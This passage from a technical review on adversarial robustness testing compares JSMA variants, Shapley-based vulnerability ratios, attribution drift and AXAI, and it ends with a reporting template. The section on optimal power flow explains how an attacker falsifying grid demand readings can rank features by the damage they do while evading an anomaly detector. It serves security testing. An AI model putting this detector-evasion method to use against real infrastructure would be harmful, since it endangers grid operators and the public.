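FastJSMA matched JSMA's success rate while running about 35 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100. JSMA and weighted JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet. Weighted JSMA was still the strongest attack on both CIFAR datasets, so it is the better choice for a tester with small images and enough time.

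The ImageNet budget is 0.39% of the pixels, half the 0.78% the paper gives. Success depends heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, FastJSMA's success rate rose from 26.0% with 2 pixels to 69.5% with 50.

Gao and colleagues present FastJSMA as a way to keep JSMA's interpretability with less computation, but their experiments measure success and speed. Two attacks can succeed equally often while changing different pixels. Before using FastJSMA to rank features, a tester should check on a sample of small images that it chooses roughly the same pixels as JSMA.

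### Combining impact with detectability

A feature with a large effect on the output can still be a poor target for an attacker if changing it triggers a detector. Chowdhury and colleagues account for this in their 2026 study of optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading the grid. They trained a neural network to predict these settings from the electricity demand at each point on the grid. The attacker falsifies the demand readings, and a detector checks whether the readings relate to each other as they normally do.

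#### Shapley values

The study measures both effects with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. Switching the features one at a time from baseline values to their actual values can change the output at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

In the multiplication example, switching x₁ from 0 to 0.8 adds nothing if x₁ is switched before x₂, and 0.64 if it is switched after. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.32, and x₂ has the same value. The method therefore credits both features for an interaction that the single-feature test missed. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so software such as SHAP often has to approximate the values. The values also depend on the baseline.

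#### The ratio and the reference rankings

Chowdhury and colleagues calculate one set of Shapley values for the network that predicts generator settings. They calculate another for an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal demand readings. A feature with a strong influence on the reproduction should be easier for a detector to notice when it changes. The vulnerability score of feature i is:

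Vᵢ = (Shapley value for the generator settings) / (Shapley value for the autoencoder)

A feature with an impact of 6 and a detectability of 3 scores 2, while one with an impact of 4 and a detectability of 1 scores 4. The ratio can mislead when the detectability is tiny. An impact of 0.01 and a detectability of 0.001 give a score of 10, although the feature can do almost no harm.

To check the scores, the researchers built reference rankings by changing one feature at a time on 5,000 separate examples. For each feature, they used binary search in both directions to find the largest change that a detector missed. They then measured how much that change altered the predicted generator settings and summed the results over all examples. They did this for six detectors, four of them based on autoencoders.

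The table shows how many of the top-ranked features also appeared at the top of the reference rankings. Each range covers the six detectors. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

| System | Input features | Share of features compared | Overlap using impact alone | Overlap using the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 44 | Top 10% | 20–60% | 80% |
| 30-bus | 44 | Top 20% | 56–67% | 78–89% |
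| 57-bus | 84 | Top 10% | 22–33% | 78–89% |
| 57-bus | 84 | Top 20% | 29–41% | 82–94% |
| 118-bus | 198 | Top 10% | 20–25% | 70–75% |
| 118-bus | 198 | Top 20% | 20–28% | 73–78% |

The ratio did better in every comparison. On the largest system, impact alone was barely better than chance for the top 20%, where a random list would overlap by about 20%. This is strong evidence that importance and vulnerability can differ once a detector is present.

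The overlap percentages for the smallest system are coarse because its top 10% contains only five features, so each feature changes the overlap by 20 points.

The reference rankings also have limits. They cover only changes to single features, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, and a coordinated change to several features that keeps the readings consistent could be much more harmful. Adding up the damage over all examples can hide a feature that matters in only a few operating conditions. The search also keeps the direction that allows the larger undetected change, even if the other direction would do more damage.

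### Attribution before and after an attack

Another approach calculates attributions on the original and attacked inputs, then measures how much each feature's score changes. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, call this change attribution drift. They trained small neural networks to detect phishing websites and malicious network traffic, then attacked them with FGSM and PGD, using perturbations of up to 0.3 standard deviations. For 256 test inputs per dataset, they compared each feature's average absolute gradient with its average absolute change in SHAP value.

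They conclude that the same features rank highest on both gradient and drift. But the phishing features they highlight for high gradients, such as insecure forms and the number of dashes, differ from those they highlight for high drift, which concern redirects and external resources. They do not give a correlation between the two rankings.

Some agreement would be expected anyway. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. An FGSM step of size ε therefore changes the SHAP value by ε times the absolute weight, unless the input is clipped. Drift then ranks the features in the same order as the gradient does, so it is not independent evidence of which features are vulnerable.

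The PGD attack in the study was too weak to show the worst case. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy on the phishing data fell from about 0.91 to 0.30 under FGSM, but only to about 0.72 under PGD. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the smaller drop to projection. A simpler explanation is that PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1. PGD overtook FGSM in their later tests with longer steps, which supports this explanation. A tester should check that the attack works before measuring drift.

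#### Drift without errors

Attributions can change a lot while predictions stay the same. The follow-up study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a boosted-tree phishing detector with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input. The detector's output is flat between thresholds, so the estimates were nearly useless, and average accuracy across the budgets fell only from 0.981 to 0.980. The SHAP attributions still drifted. High accuracy under ZOO did not mean the model was robust, since Square Attack cut average accuracy to 0.362.

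The same study summarises drift with an Explainability Stability Index, where a higher value means more stable. It divides the drift at each budget by the drift at the largest budget, averages the results, and subtracts the average from 1. Multiplying every drift value by ten leaves the index unchanged, so the index measures how drift grows with the budget, not how large the drift is. On one dataset of encrypted traffic, boosted trees scored as more stable than a random forest under Square Attack, although their raw SHAP values moved about ten times as much. The raw comparison is also unreliable, because the two models' SHAP values were in different units.

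An attacker can also target the explanation directly. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) made small changes to images that hardly affected the network's output but changed its explanation to one they had chosen. They did this on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet using only the logits and the explanation. Large drift in an explanation therefore shows that it is unstable, which matters to an analyst who relies on it, but does not show that the feature can cause an error.

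### Can PGD changes explain a prediction?

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that an attack has to find the features that matter to a model, so its changes to the input can serve as an explanation. Their method, AXAI, uses PGD with an ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components, which a signed step discards, so AXAI avoids the main objection to inferring feature importance from FGSM changes.

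AXAI keeps the pixels with the largest positive and negative changes, usually the top and bottom 15%. It groups nearby pixels of similar colour into segments, then highlights the segments with the highest share of strongly changed pixels.

The best evidence of which features make a network vulnerable comes from attacking only some of them. When PGD changed only the outer 30% of features by size of change, accuracy was 16% for a CIFAR-10 network and 7% for an ImageNet network. When it changed only the middle 70%, accuracy was 78% and 88%. The minority of features with the largest changes therefore accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

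One CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the others. Attacking the middle 80% of features left 26% accuracy, while attacking the middle 90%, which includes all of those features, left 50%. The larger set should allow at least as much damage, so one of the figures may be wrong or the attack may have worked poorly.

The experiment is also partly circular because it selects the features that the attack changed most, then shows that these changes matter most to the attack. The result supports using ℓ2 PGD to locate vulnerability, but a feature can be important to the original prediction and still be hard to exploit with a small change.

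An example in the longer 2020 version of the paper illustrates the difference. PGD changed a network's answer for a photograph from "convertible" to "sports car", and AXAI highlighted the doors. Blurring the doors changed the answer in the same way, which is good independent evidence for the explanation. But both kinds of car have similar wheels, so altering the wheels would do little to change the answer from one to the other, even if they helped the network recognise a car. The explanation shows what separates the class from the most similar alternative, so it could change if the model had a different set of classes.

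AXAI took 6.6 seconds per image on a CPU, compared with 35 for SHAP and 105 for LIME. However, Rahnama and Tseng compare explanation quality mainly by showing example images. They found that one-step and PGD attacks gave explanations that looked the same, but small differences appeared with fifty times as many segments, so using fewer segments may hide some disagreement between attacks.

Some attacks also exploit the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified. In those cases, the changes to the input may reveal a real weakness without showing anything about how the network normally recognises the class.

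### A reporting template

A useful report shows how harm varies across inputs, the results for each class, and the uncertainty in the ranking. The table shows an invented entry for one feature of a phishing detector, tested on 1,000 inputs that the model initially classified correctly.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Feature and allowed change | Length of the web address, up to 5 characters either way |
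| Distribution over inputs | Loss of margin: median 0.02, 95th percentile 1.4 |
| Errors from this feature alone | 60 of 1,000 inputs (6.0%) |
| Results by class | 58 of 400 phishing sites (14.5%); 2 of 600 legitimate sites (0.3%) |
| Random changes within the same limit | 4 of 1,000 inputs |
| Full attack with this feature frozen | Robust accuracy rises from 41% to 55% |
| Rank when resampling the inputs | First in just over 80% of resamples |
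| Rank when retraining the model | First in 3 of 5 models |

The median in this example suggests the feature is harmless, but the 95th percentile and the results by class show it is a serious weakness for some phishing sites.

To estimate how much the ranking depends on the choice of inputs, the tester draws 1,000 inputs from the test set with replacement, recalculates the ranking, and repeats this many times. Suppose the second-ranked feature causes 50 errors, none of them on the same inputs as the first feature's 60. The difference of 10 has a standard error of about 10.5, so the order of the two features is uncertain even with 1,000 inputs.

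Resampling does not show how much the ranking depends on one training run. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* repeated its comparison of random forests and boosted trees with five random seeds, which also changed the split between training and test data. On one dataset, the random forest's average lead on the stability index was 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.082, and it was ahead in only three of the five runs. The study rightly calls that ordering inconclusive. A ranking of features should be repeated with several seeds in the same way, and features whose order changes between runs should be reported as tied.
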